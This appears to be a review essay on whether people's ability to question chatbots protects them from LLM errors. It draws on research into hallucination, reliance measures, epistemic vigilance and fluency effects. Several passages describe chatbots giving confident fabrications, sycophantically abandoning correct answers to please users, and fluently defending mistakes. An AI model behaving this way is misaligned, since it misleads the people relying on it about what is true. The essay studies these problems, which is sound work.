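# Does being able to question a chatbot make people less likely to believe its mistakes?

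## Trust, reliance and what it takes for an answer to be open to challenge

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large bodies of text and generate their own answers in ordinary prose. Some of those answers are wrong. Newspapers and web articles can be wrong too, but a chatbot's reader can ask where a figure comes from, or say that the answer is mistaken, and get a response within seconds. Researchers disagree about whether this makes people more careful about what they accept or more trusting, partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

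In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 participants four short health texts each, two true and two false. Each participant saw all four in the same format, either as online articles, forum posts or conversations with ChatGPT. One false text claimed that 80 percent of people with high blood pressure need no drugs for it, a claim that could seriously harm a patient who acted on it. The other promoted urine therapy. Participants rated each text's credibility, meaning how accurate and believable they found it, from 1 to 5. The false texts averaged 2.17 as articles and 2.56 as chats, while the true texts had similar averages of 3.17 and 3.09.

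Discernment is the difference between how credible people find true information and how credible they find false information. In this experiment it was 0.99 for the article, 0.53 for the chat and 0.37 for the forum. Chat readers could still tell true from false, but only about half as well as article readers. The forum's even lower score suggests that the effect does not depend on AI. The effect also cannot depend on asking questions, because participants saw only static images and could not ask any. The formats also differed in ways that have little to do with conversation (the article had a photograph and sharing buttons, while the chat had no pictures), so the scores do not show how much of the difference is due to the chat layout.

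### How an answer can be wrong without looking wrong

Bad spelling and muddled sentences suggest to readers that the writer may not know the subject. LLM output rarely has these flaws, even when it is wrong, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from enough correct text, but a model can't work out a stranger's birthday this way, so it can write a flawless sentence with the wrong date.

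Their argument compares writing with judging. Imagine a test in which a program must sort statements into valid ones and errors, with half of each. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and one can count as "valid" whatever scores above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that, after the first stage of training and apart from correction terms that are usually small:

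rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes on the sorting test

Where facts have no pattern, a model can only guess which statements are true, so the text it generates must contain errors. Under the theory, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Companies refine the model after this stage and could teach it then to decline to answer when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this, because if a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing is always the better policy. They asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all well formed and all wrong. Fluency, or how easy a text is to read and understand, is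 thus a poor guide to truth. Tone is no better. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that models present fabrications in the same confident language as facts.

The best models of late 2026 still make mistakes often enough to matter. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a running comparison of models, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on a test of factual knowledge, at 79 percent, though some of the remainder may be refusals, which the test does not penalise. Models do better on easy questions but still get some wrong. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports on a Google DeepMind exam that measures how often models get easy questions right every time, on which the top model scored 92.4 percent. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff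 at the British fact-checking charity put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some of the recurring failures were hard to spot from the answer alone, such as an outdated figure given as current, or a rule from one part of the UK given as if it applied in all four nations.

### Trusting an answer and acting on it

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a source will be right or helpful when one cannot be sure, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on an answer or adopting it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or may generally trust the adviser but reject a particular recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people rely on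 systems for reasons other than trust, such as saving time.

Trust and reliance are only loosely related. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18 percent of the variation. Evidence that people trust a chatbot more when it converses therefore doesn't show whether they accept more of its mistakes. Credibility ratings like those for the blood-pressure claim have the same limit, because participants in that study didn't have to make any treatment decisions.

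Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. A study needs to look at both errors, because a reader who rejects every answer never over-relies but also gets no use out of the chatbot.

Calibration of trust is how closely a person's confidence in answers matches how often those answers are correct. It is easily confused with discernment, which is being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. If a chatbot is right 80 percent of the time and a user feels 80 percent sure of every answer, the user's trust is perfectly calibrated on average. But the user is equally sure of right and wrong answers, so they have no discernment and will probably accept every mistake.

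Whether anyone can do better depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no identifiable pattern. If all errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow the AI if it is right more often than the person, and never follow it if it is right less often. An invented birthday is close to a random error. Readers can't detect it from the sentence alone, so they need more information, and being able to ask questions might help them get it.

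### Two measures of reliance

Counting how often people agree with an AI adviser doesn't show whether the advice persuaded them or they already thought the same. Most researchers address this by having participants decide on their own, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this kind of design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

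Schemmer and colleagues based two measures on it. They leave out cases where the person's first decision matches the advice, because nobody can then tell whose judgement the person relied on. If each decision is either right or wrong, four outcomes remain.

| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
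| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first decision and right advice in which the person switches. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first decision and wrong advice in which the person holds firm. As formulas:

RAIR = switches to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first decision and right advice

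RSR = refusals of wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first decision and wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would have taken all the good advice and none of the bad.

Someone who faces ten cases of each type might switch six times when the advice is right, giving a RAIR of 0.6, and refuse it twice when it is wrong, giving an RSR of 0.2. The advice helps this person in six cases, but they over-rely on it heavily and end up worse off, with 8 right decisions out of 20 instead of the 10 they began with. You can't see this from the number of switches alone. This person switched 14 times, but so would someone who took all ten pieces of right advice and only four of the wrong ones, and they would finish with 16 right.

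Real participants can err in the opposite direction. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI adviser to help. Those who saw only the advice had an RAIR of about 0.30 and an RSR of about 0.72, which means they mostly stuck to their first decision, right or wrong. When the adviser also highlighted the words that had influenced its prediction, RAIR rose to about 0.39 while RSR barely changed.

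A low RSR matters less if the adviser is seldom wrong. The reviewing AI was right 86 percent of the time in general, but the experimenters chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of them, which gave them enough bad advice to study how people handle it. Suppose the person with scores of 0.6 and 0.2 disagrees with an adviser 100 times, and the adviser is right in 90 of those cases. That person's right decisions rise from 10 to 56. The two measures describe how people respond to right and wrong advice, so whether the advice helps or harms them overall also depends on how much of each they get.

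The measures fit chatbots imperfectly for other reasons too. People often ask a chatbot because they have no first answer. Others already believe a false claim and the chatbot confirms it, a case that RAIR and RSR leave out. The older method of counting, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of their 22 studies, does class this as over-reliance. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, an LLM's answer can also be partly correct, so neither accepting nor rejecting all of it is quite right.

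### Five things "interactive" can mean

When researchers describe a chatbot as interactive, they may have any of these in mind:

1. The text looks like a chat.
2. The reader may ask a question.
3. The reader does ask one.
4. The reply bears on whether the answer is true.
5. The reader can check the claim outside the chat.

Studies differ in which of these they vary, and a result about one need not carry over to the others.

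Some experiments vary only how the text is presented. Static text is text on a finished page that cannot respond to the reader. Conversational presentation shows text as a turn in a chat, whether or not the reader can reply. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) showed some participants videos of a chatbot's answer being typed out and gave others the same words as an encyclopedia entry. A further group listened to a voice assistant. An experiment like this can detect the influence of social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being. A chat layout might also prompt the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are more objective and accurate than people. But because participants could not type anything, the experiment cannot show whether asking questions protects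 people from believing mistakes.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), some participants could ask questions about an AI's predictions. All 306 participants judged loan applications, saw the AI's prediction and could then revise their decision. Some got no explanation of the prediction, some got a dashboard of explanations, some used a scripted chat with buttons, and some typed freely to an LLM-based assistant. Asking was partly compulsory, since the scripted chat continued until the participant had received at least two different explanations. The ready-made questions were also mostly about how the system reached its prediction, for example which features of the applicant counted most. The answers may help a person judge the prediction, but they fall short of evidence that it is right.

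Outside the laboratory, users choose whether to question a chatbot. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) classified users' replies in real chatbot conversations. Users were checking if they asked for evidence or confirmation without offering a rival answer, as in "Are you sure?", and challenging if they said an answer was wrong or proposed a different one. Checking and challenging together made up 28.7 percent of replies to a claim or recommendation that the user could have verified. Most replies did neither, which is hard to interpret because transcripts don't record private doubts or searches in another browser tab.

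Questioning a chatbot also achieves little unless its reply bears on whether the claim is true. A reader who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that made the claim, and it may give a reason or just repeat itself. It may also back down from a correct answer, because models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Challengeability is the degree to which a reader can question an answer and get a reply that bears on whether it is true. A screenshot of a chat has none, and a live chatbot that agrees with every objection has very little. The experiment in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) is hard to classify by this definition. Participants chatted with a bot that made a false statement about health or nutrition, and a correction followed from the same bot, an "expert" bot or a web page. The correction bore on the truth, but it was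 part of the procedure and came whether or not anyone questioned the false statement.

Readers can check an answer outside the chat only if they have a source to consult. Biswas and Lin give the example of an assistant that answers, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." This sounds sourced, but without a link the reader still has to find the notice. The experiment in *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared five versions of a conversational search tool, four that displayed citations in different ways and one that showed no sources. A working link lets the reader check the source, but the linked page may not support the claim.

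## The view that being able to question an answer protects the reader

Plato made an early case for this view in the *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who invents writing and boasts that it will make people wiser. A king replies that people who read without instruction will only appear wise. Socrates then compares writing to painting. Painted figures look alive but don't answer questions, and written words, if you question them, "always say only one and the same thing" (275d–e, translation from the Perseus online library). He adds that writing also reaches readers who can't understand it, and that when someone attacks it unfairly, its author has to defend it.

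If a web page claims that 80 percent of people with high blood pressure need no drugs, a puzzled reader can only reread the sentence. A doctor who said the same thing would have to explain where the figure came from, and might find that they couldn't. A chatbot can also reply and adapt its explanation to the person asking, so it seems to escape Socrates' complaint about writing. But *Plato Warned Us About ChatGPT*, a Templeton Ideas essay by a philosopher who teaches ancient Greek thought, likens LLMs to writing, as a technology that may weaken the skills it imitates.

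### How people notice that something is wrong

Questioning an answer only helps people who have some ability to tell good answers from bad. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have this ability, which they call epistemic vigilance, a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from other people. We depend on others for much of what we know, but they sometimes gain by misleading us. If listeners couldn't filter out enough misinformation, listening would not be worth the risk. People communicate constantly, so they are probably filtering fairly well. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but still watch where they are going.

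Listeners direct some of this vigilance at the source. They consider whether a speaker is competent and means well, and even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before. Listeners can also be vigilant about the content. To understand a statement, they have to call related beliefs to mind, and this may expose a contradiction. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Because you know that medical training takes many years, you notice the conflict as you take in her claim, without setting out to check it. You must then either doubt Lucy or give up your belief about Gil.

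Some experiments seem to show that people are more gullible than this. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave participants sentences about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When distracted during the signal, participants tended to remember false sentences as true, as if they had believed them by default. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Hasson and colleagues (2005) ran a similar experiment in which some statements would have mattered if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and participants did not automatically accept these.

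Even so, checking for contradictions only works if the reader already believes something relevant. If a chatbot invents a stranger's birthday, the reader knows nothing that contradicts it, and has little reason to suspect a chatbot that is usually right.

### Why people may reason better in an argument than alone

A vigilant listener may refuse to take a claim on trust, even from an honest speaker. The speaker can then offer reasons, showing that rejecting the claim would be inconsistent with things the listener already accepts. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) propose that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and judge others' attempts to persuade them. They call this the argumentative theory.

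Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, is a puzzling defect if reasoning exists to help individuals think better on their own, which is the more common view. The bias does less harm in an argument, because each side looks for support for its own position and for flaws in the other's. A person thinking alone has nobody to look for the flaws. The theory therefore predicts that people reason best when they argue with someone who disagrees.

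Mercier and Sperber's most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task. In a typical version, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Many choose E and 4, but the right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

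When Moshman and Geil (1998) set this task, about 9 percent of people working alone solved it, compared with 70 percent of groups that discussed it. Later experiments found smaller gains, from 9 to 50 percent in Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) and from 20 to 63 percent in Mercier and colleagues (2016).

The groups probably did more than copy their best member. If 9 percent of people can solve the task alone, a group of five has only about a 38 percent chance of including someone who can. Mercier and Sperber add that, according to transcripts, most participants changed their minds only after others had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong. They also report that in many group experiments nobody had the full answer at the start, and the members combined the parts each of them had right.

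This is good evidence that argument can correct mistakes, but the selection task has an answer that anyone can verify once they hear the reason, and many questions people ask chatbots have no such answer. The benefit also depends on disagreement. Mercier and Sperber note that when people who already agree discuss a topic, they give each other more reasons for their opinion and become more convinced of it. A sycophantic chatbot could have the same effect on a user who starts out wrong.

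Groups may also be weaker at rejecting bad arguments, which is what a chatbot's reader most needs to do. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso had 239 Argentinian undergraduates judge, alone or in groups, whether short logical arguments were valid. Groups did better overall, but not significantly better on the invalid arguments.

The evolutionary part of the theory matters less here. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that it also came to support private reflection and decision-making. If so, a careful reader can also think critically about a printed page. The case for questioning chatbots can still hold, because it only requires that exchange helps people think critically.

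### The case for building AI that people can contest

Some researchers want designers to make AI systems open to objections. Much of this research concerns automated decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, but this right is little use to someone who can't find out what went wrong. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, argue that a contestable system has to explain itself, exchange messages with the person objecting, and correct any fault the objection exposes. The person has to give reasons for the objection.

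Leofante and colleagues criticise common methods of explaining AI decisions for giving one explanation and no chance to follow it up. In their example, a bank's system refuses a loan because the applicant has taken career breaks. Once the applicant knows this, they can produce evidence that their employer encouraged the breaks for training, and the bank can revise its rule to allow for such cases. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which a correction to one case can also improve decisions in later cases.

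Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, suggest letting people query a model several times to test their own ideas about a decision. A rejected loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would have changed the result. Huang and Grote also point out that contesting a decision leaves the person affected to find the error. A loan applicant is fairly well placed to do this, since they know the bank refused them, want the decision overturned and know their own work history. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness may have no idea that the answer is wrong.

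Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, would shift some of this burden to the AI. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) describes a history professor who asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson and got a smooth summary of the "general consensus". A trained historian would ask who put this account together, from what sources, and what other accounts exist. Most readers lack that training, so Sarkar wants AI to act as a "provocateur" that raises such questions itself or sets out the evidence for and against its claims.

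Sarkar's proposal supports only part of the case for questioning chatbots, because it has the AI question the user. Sarkar also thinks designers should look beyond chat, partly because constant criticism would frustrate people. The article doesn't test the idea, but it cites an older finding by Gavriel Salomon that software that periodically asked students critical questions produced lasting gains in reading comprehension. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) combine both kinds of questioning in an AI adviser that answers the user's questions and challenges the user's reasoning.

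### Four premises

Applied to chatbots, the argument needs four premises:

1. Noticing: when an answer is wrong, the reader notices a reason to doubt it.
2. Voicing: the reader puts the doubt to the chatbot.
3. Reply: the chatbot's reply differs depending on whether its answer was wrong.
4. Updating: the reader draws the right conclusion from the reply, and so gives up wrong answers and keeps right ones.

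The reply premise requires a chatbot to stand by its correct answers as well as admit its mistakes. *Certainty robustness* (2026) says that a model asked "Are you sure?" should ideally keep a correct answer and change only a wrong one. A sycophantic chatbot that backs down whether its answer is right or wrong doesn't meet this requirement.

Different evidence bears on each premise:

| Premise | Questions that test it |
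| --- | --- |
| Noticing | Are people less confident in wrong answers than in right ones? Do a chat layout, a confident tone or citations make them less likely to doubt? |
| Voicing | How often do people question chatbot answers, and what leads them to do so? |
| Reply | What does a chatbot's reply to a challenge reveal about its first answer? |
| Updating | Does a two-way exchange change beliefs more than a written message, and does it make them more accurate? |
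| All four together | Do people make better decisions when they can question an AI adviser? |

Even if each premise holds fairly often, the overall benefit can be small. Suppose a reader gets 100 wrong answers, doubts 50 of them and questions the chatbot about 25. The chatbot's reply exposes the mistake in 20 of those cases, and the reader accepts the correction in 18. By asking questions, the reader has caught 18 of the 100 mistakes.

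The gain over a printed page is smaller still, because readers of a page can have doubts too. With only a page to read, this reader might have rejected 10 of the same 25 wrong answers out of suspicion, which leaves a gain of 8. If questioning had exposed only 5 of the mistakes and the chatbot had defended the other 20 convincingly, the reader would have been better off with the page. Questioning therefore protects people only if it leads them to reject more mistakes than their own doubts would have.

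### The objection that a chatbot does not know what it is talking about

In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates praises speech that can answer back and that comes from someone who knows the subject. Phaedrus takes him to mean "the living and breathing word of him who knows", and Socrates agrees. Such a speaker can use that knowledge to answer questions and can see when an objection is right. He is also accountable for what he says. Sperber and colleagues note that people who make an assertion commit themselves to providing genuine information, and that misleading people they deal with regularly can damage their reputation.

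An LLM generates its defence of a claim in the same way it generated the claim, and it has no reputation of its own to protect, although the company that sells it does, so it may defend a mistake as fluently as a fact. Philosophers interviewed for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) similarly complained that when they pointed out problems, the models produced corrections that sounded convincing but didn't address the point. Models have become much better at reasoning since then, so this may happen less often now. When it does, a chatbot is more misleading than the writing Plato criticised for being unable to answer questions, because the reader comes away with an extra reason to believe the mistake.

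The best reply is that a good argument doesn't depend on who gives it. Sperber and colleagues take this point from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that someone giving a logical argument intends the listener to be persuaded by its premises rather than by trust in the speaker. Once someone has explained why the 7 matters in the selection task, you can see that they are right even if they were guessing. Socrates criticizes Phaedrus for caring who is speaking, and says that people in earlier times were content to listen to an oak or a rock, "provided only it spoke the truth". The reply premise doesn't require knowledge either, just as a thermometer has no knowledge of the weather but its reading still changes with the temperature.

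This answers the objection well for claims whose reasons the reader can judge, such as a step in a proof or an inference from facts they already know. It is a weaker answer for bare facts such as birthdays, because any source the chatbot names is another claim the reader has to check.

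## The view that conversation makes people less critical

Being able to question a chatbot only helps people who suspect that something is wrong and say so. If using a chatbot feels like talking to a helpful person, people may doubt its answers less than they would the same words on a page, and so may never ask the question that would expose a mistake.

Five psychological mechanisms could make people less critical in conversation with a chatbot. Researchers described all of them before ChatGPT existed, in experiments on topics such as tutoring programs, made-up words and people's understanding of zips, so applying each one to chatbots requires some extra assumptions.

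### Politeness towards computers

If a teacher asks you how good their lesson was, you will probably be kinder than if someone else asks. Reeves and Nass (1996) found that people do the same with computers, rating a computer's performance more highly when that computer asked the questions than when a different one did. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews a series of such experiments and concludes that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", meaning out of habit and without believing that the machine is a person. Researchers call this idea "computers are social actors", or CASA.

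*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the original politeness experiment. A computer taught participants 20 facts about American culture, such as that 43 percent of American teenagers kiss on the first date. It then tested them, marked the test and praised its own teaching. Participants who rated the computer on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, while those who used an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5. The program had no face or voice and called itself "this computer" instead of "I", so it gave participants little reason to treat it as a person, much less than a modern chatbot does.

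People also expect anyone they talk with to be truthful. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argues that conversation is normally cooperative and that speakers follow certain maxims. The maxim of quality, "Try to make your contribution one that is true", forbids saying things you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Grice compares this to cooking, where you don't expect a helper to hand you salt when you need sugar. When a language model guesses a stranger's birthday, it lacks adequate evidence, but a reader who assumes it follows the maxim will take the guess for knowledge.

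This may not favour chatbots over web pages, since readers also expect an encyclopedia to be true. Grice considered the idea that talking is like a contract, in which we expect more of people once they join us in a task, such as a passer-by who starts helping to mend our car. That would favour a chatbot that works through a problem with its user, but Grice was not satisfied with the idea, partly because it doesn't fit exchanges such as letter writing.

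The politeness result may not hold today. Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people instead of the original 20, and the average rating was 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar attributes this to people responding socially only to technology that is new to them, in which case the effect would fade for chatbots too. Heyselaar also suggests that participants may now assume computers share data, and so were polite on both. Chance may also have contributed to the original result, since each group had only ten people. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that CASA should still apply to chatbots, because they are fairly new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. This is a reasonable guess, but people do seem to care what they are talking to. When Schechtman and Horowitz had participants hold a text conversation with a scripted program, those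 who thought they were talking to a person behaved quite differently from those who knew it was a program.

People can also be polite to a tutor without believing what it teaches. The experiment is more relevant to whether people voice their doubts, because someone reluctant to criticise a computer "to its face" may also be reluctant to tell a chatbot it is wrong.

### Shortcuts about machines

People can't check everything they read, so they often judge information by how it reaches them. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) sets out how this might work. The model is named after four features of digital media: modality (such as text or sound), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Each feature supplies cues that trigger heuristics (rules of thumb), which shape how credible the content seems. For example, if a shopping website invites a visitor to chat with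 an adviser, the visitor may take this as a sign of good service and conclude that the site's information must be good too, without examining it.

One of these rules is the machine heuristic. Sundar bases it on an experiment with Clifford Nass in which everyone read the same online news stories. Some participants thought news editors had chosen the stories, while others thought the computer had. Those who credited the computer rated the stories higher in quality. Sundar's explanation is that people assume a computer has no political bias. But participants gave even better ratings to stories they believed other users had chosen, so a preference for machines can't fully explain the ratings.

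There is also a negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines lack human intuition and flexibility. In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) developed a questionnaire to measure people's assumptions about machines, and the descriptions they identified included "expert" and "fair" but also "rigid". People might trust an AI fact-checker for its accuracy or distrust it for lacking the judgement to weigh evidence. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 291 American adults about human and AI fact-checkers. The more the interface triggered the positive machine heuristic, the more people trusted it.

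A chatty manner should weaken both heuristics, because it makes the chatbot seem less like a machine. Users may then trust its answers a little less on factual questions, such as the population of Chile, because it no longer seems impartial, but more on personal ones, such as whether to leave their partner, because the answers seem to come from someone who understands. Sundar similarly expects the machine heuristic to help with tasks such as selecting news, and social presence to help with emotional matters.

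This flexibility is also the model's main weakness, because almost any result would fit it unless researchers specify in advance which heuristic a chat will trigger. Sundar lists many heuristics, and the same feature can trigger some that raise credibility and others that lower it. A new type of display, for example, might seem cool or might seem like a gimmick. Sundar also cites the "interactivity paradox", in which people say in surveys that they want interactive features but tend to react badly to them in experiments.

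### Believing first and doubting later

Gilbert's experiment with Hopi words, which Sperber and colleagues criticise, tested two old theories of belief. Descartes thought people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that understanding a claim already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares the mind to a library. In Descartes' library, fiction gets a red tag and non-fiction a blue one, so an untagged book is obviously unsorted. In Spinoza's, only fiction gets a tag, so a new novel looks like non-fiction until the librarian has read and tagged it. The two systems give different results only if something interrupts the librarian before the tagging is finished.

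The researchers therefore interrupted 35 students while they were learning the supposed Hopi words. A tone sometimes sounded just after the signal "true" or "false", and the student had to press a button. Students later identified true sentences correctly about as often with the interruption (58 percent) as without it (55 percent), but for false sentences the figure fell from 55 to 35 percent. When students wrongly thought they recognised a new sentence, they more often called it false, so a tendency to guess "true" when unsure doesn't explain the drop.

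The result is weaker than it looks from these figures. Spinoza's theory predicts that people will remember the false sentences as true, but the share who did so rose only from 21 to 33 percent, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In most of the other cases where a correct answer was lost, students no longer remembered any label.

In a later experiment, reported in *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) gave participants more reason to care by asking them to act as judges. The participants read crime reports in which false statements appeared in red, and some had to search for digits at the same time. According to *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, an essay on the experiment, the distracted judges gave an average of 5.83 years in prison when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made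 it seem worse. Undistracted judges gave 6.03 and 7.03 years, respectively.

There are several reasons to doubt that people automatically believe whatever they understand:

- Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, found that interruption matters only when learning that a claim is false tells you very little, as with the Hopi words. If a tica is not a fox, it could be anything.
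- In a second experiment, Hasson and colleagues showed people statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best" and timed how quickly they recognised related words such as "optimist". People were faster when they knew that the statement was true than when nobody had told them either way, so they had apparently suspended belief.
- Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. People mistook false claims for true ones more than the reverse if the claims were plausible, but for implausible claims the pattern was the other way round.

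Gilbert's account still has defenders. *Belief*, a philosophical paper, points out that people draw further conclusions from information they took in while distracted, just as they do from their beliefs. But as Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann note, most of the original evidence comes from fictitious facts, and readers know nothing that could contradict a claim about an imaginary animal. It seems safer to say that people tend to accept plausible claims they have no particular reason to doubt. That tendency is enough to cause trouble with chatbots, since their mistakes are usually plausible. An invented birthday is also much like the tica example, because learning that the date is wrong still leaves 365 other possibilities.

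Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which comes from research on lying, leads to a similar conclusion. In a typical experiment, people watch others make statements and try to spot the lies. They judge honest statements more accurately than lies, largely because they judge most statements to be honest. Levine argues that this is sensible when most people tell the truth most of the time. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero explain that people stop assuming honesty only when a cue, or "trigger", makes them suspect deception. A speaker's nervousness or an obvious motive to lie could be a trigger, and a chatbot shows neither.

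In Gilbert's account, distraction makes people more likely to believe false statements, whereas in Levine's even an attentive listener will believe one if nothing triggers suspicion. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, ran a version of the judge experiment with sound recordings. They told 74 students that one speaker would tell the truth about two crimes and the other would add false details. Half the students also had to count the forms of the French verb *avoir*. The false details influenced the sentences and other judgements of both groups, and distraction made no significant difference. This counts against Gilbert's explanation, but it also suggests that the problem is worse than he thought, because giving people time to concentrate may not solve it. The result doesn't fit Levine's theory perfectly either, since a warning that a speaker is unreliable should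 readily trigger suspicion.

### Easy reading

Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed in 1999 that legibility alone can affect whether people think a statement is true. They presented statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read on a white background. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as if they were guessing, and the easy ones significantly more often. The usual explanation is that people mistake the ease of taking something in for a sign that it is true.

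Few participants would have known where Osorno is, so they had little to judge the statement by except how easy it was to read. Readers who know the subject, or have a reason to care about the answer, may rely less on that ease. Reber and Schwarz also varied only the colour of the text, whereas a chatbot's answer is easy to read mostly because of its wording. Applying their result to chatbots therefore assumes that clear prose has the same effect as clear print.

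Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and people tend to find repeated claims more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Questioning a chatbot can therefore make its claims easier to process in ways that reading a screenshot can't. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may get the same false claim again in slightly different words, and a user who asks for a simpler explanation gets one that is easier to read. Either answer could leave the user more convinced of the mistake.

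### Explanations and the feeling of understanding

Most people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. In a 2002 study, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood various devices, write out step by step how some of them work, and then rate their understanding again. The ratings fell, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities, probably because people can easily tell whether they know a name.

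A chatbot could strengthen this illusion by giving a smooth explanation whenever a user asks for one. The user follows each sentence, feels they understand the matter, and concludes the answer must be right. Participants in a loan experiment by He and colleagues relied too much on the AI, and the researchers suggest this as a reason.

The original study found that people overestimate how well they already understand things, and that trying to explain something themselves makes them more modest. It doesn't show that hearing someone else's explanation creates the illusion of understanding. The study also suggests a remedy, which is to have the user explain the answer back to the chatbot.

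### Telling the mechanisms apart

Suppose two groups read the same false claim about blood pressure, one on a web page and the other in a chat, and nobody can reply. If social presence makes people trusting, the chat group should be more likely to believe the claim. If fluency matters instead, both groups should be equally likely to believe it, because the words are identical and equally easy to read. Anderl and colleagues could compare the two explanations because their typed-out chat felt more like an intelligent being than the encyclopedia page did, but was no easier to understand.

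| Mechanism | Same words as a chat or a page | What else should increase belief in a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social rules | Chat more believable | More human-like behaviour |
| Machine heuristics | Depends on the topic | A machine-like manner for facts, a human one for personal advice |
| Spinozan belief | No difference, unless the chat is more distracting | Distraction or time pressure |
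| Truth default | Little difference, unless one format arouses more suspicion | Fewer reasons for suspicion |
| Fluency | No difference | Simpler wording, clearer print, repetition |
| Explanatory depth | No difference | More explanations |

The mechanisms should also affect belief in true answers differently. Social trust and fluency should make both right and wrong answers more believable. Distraction, on Gilbert's account, should make only wrong answers more believable, because accepting a true claim needs no second step. A rise in belief confined to false claims would reduce discernment, while a general rise might leave it unchanged.

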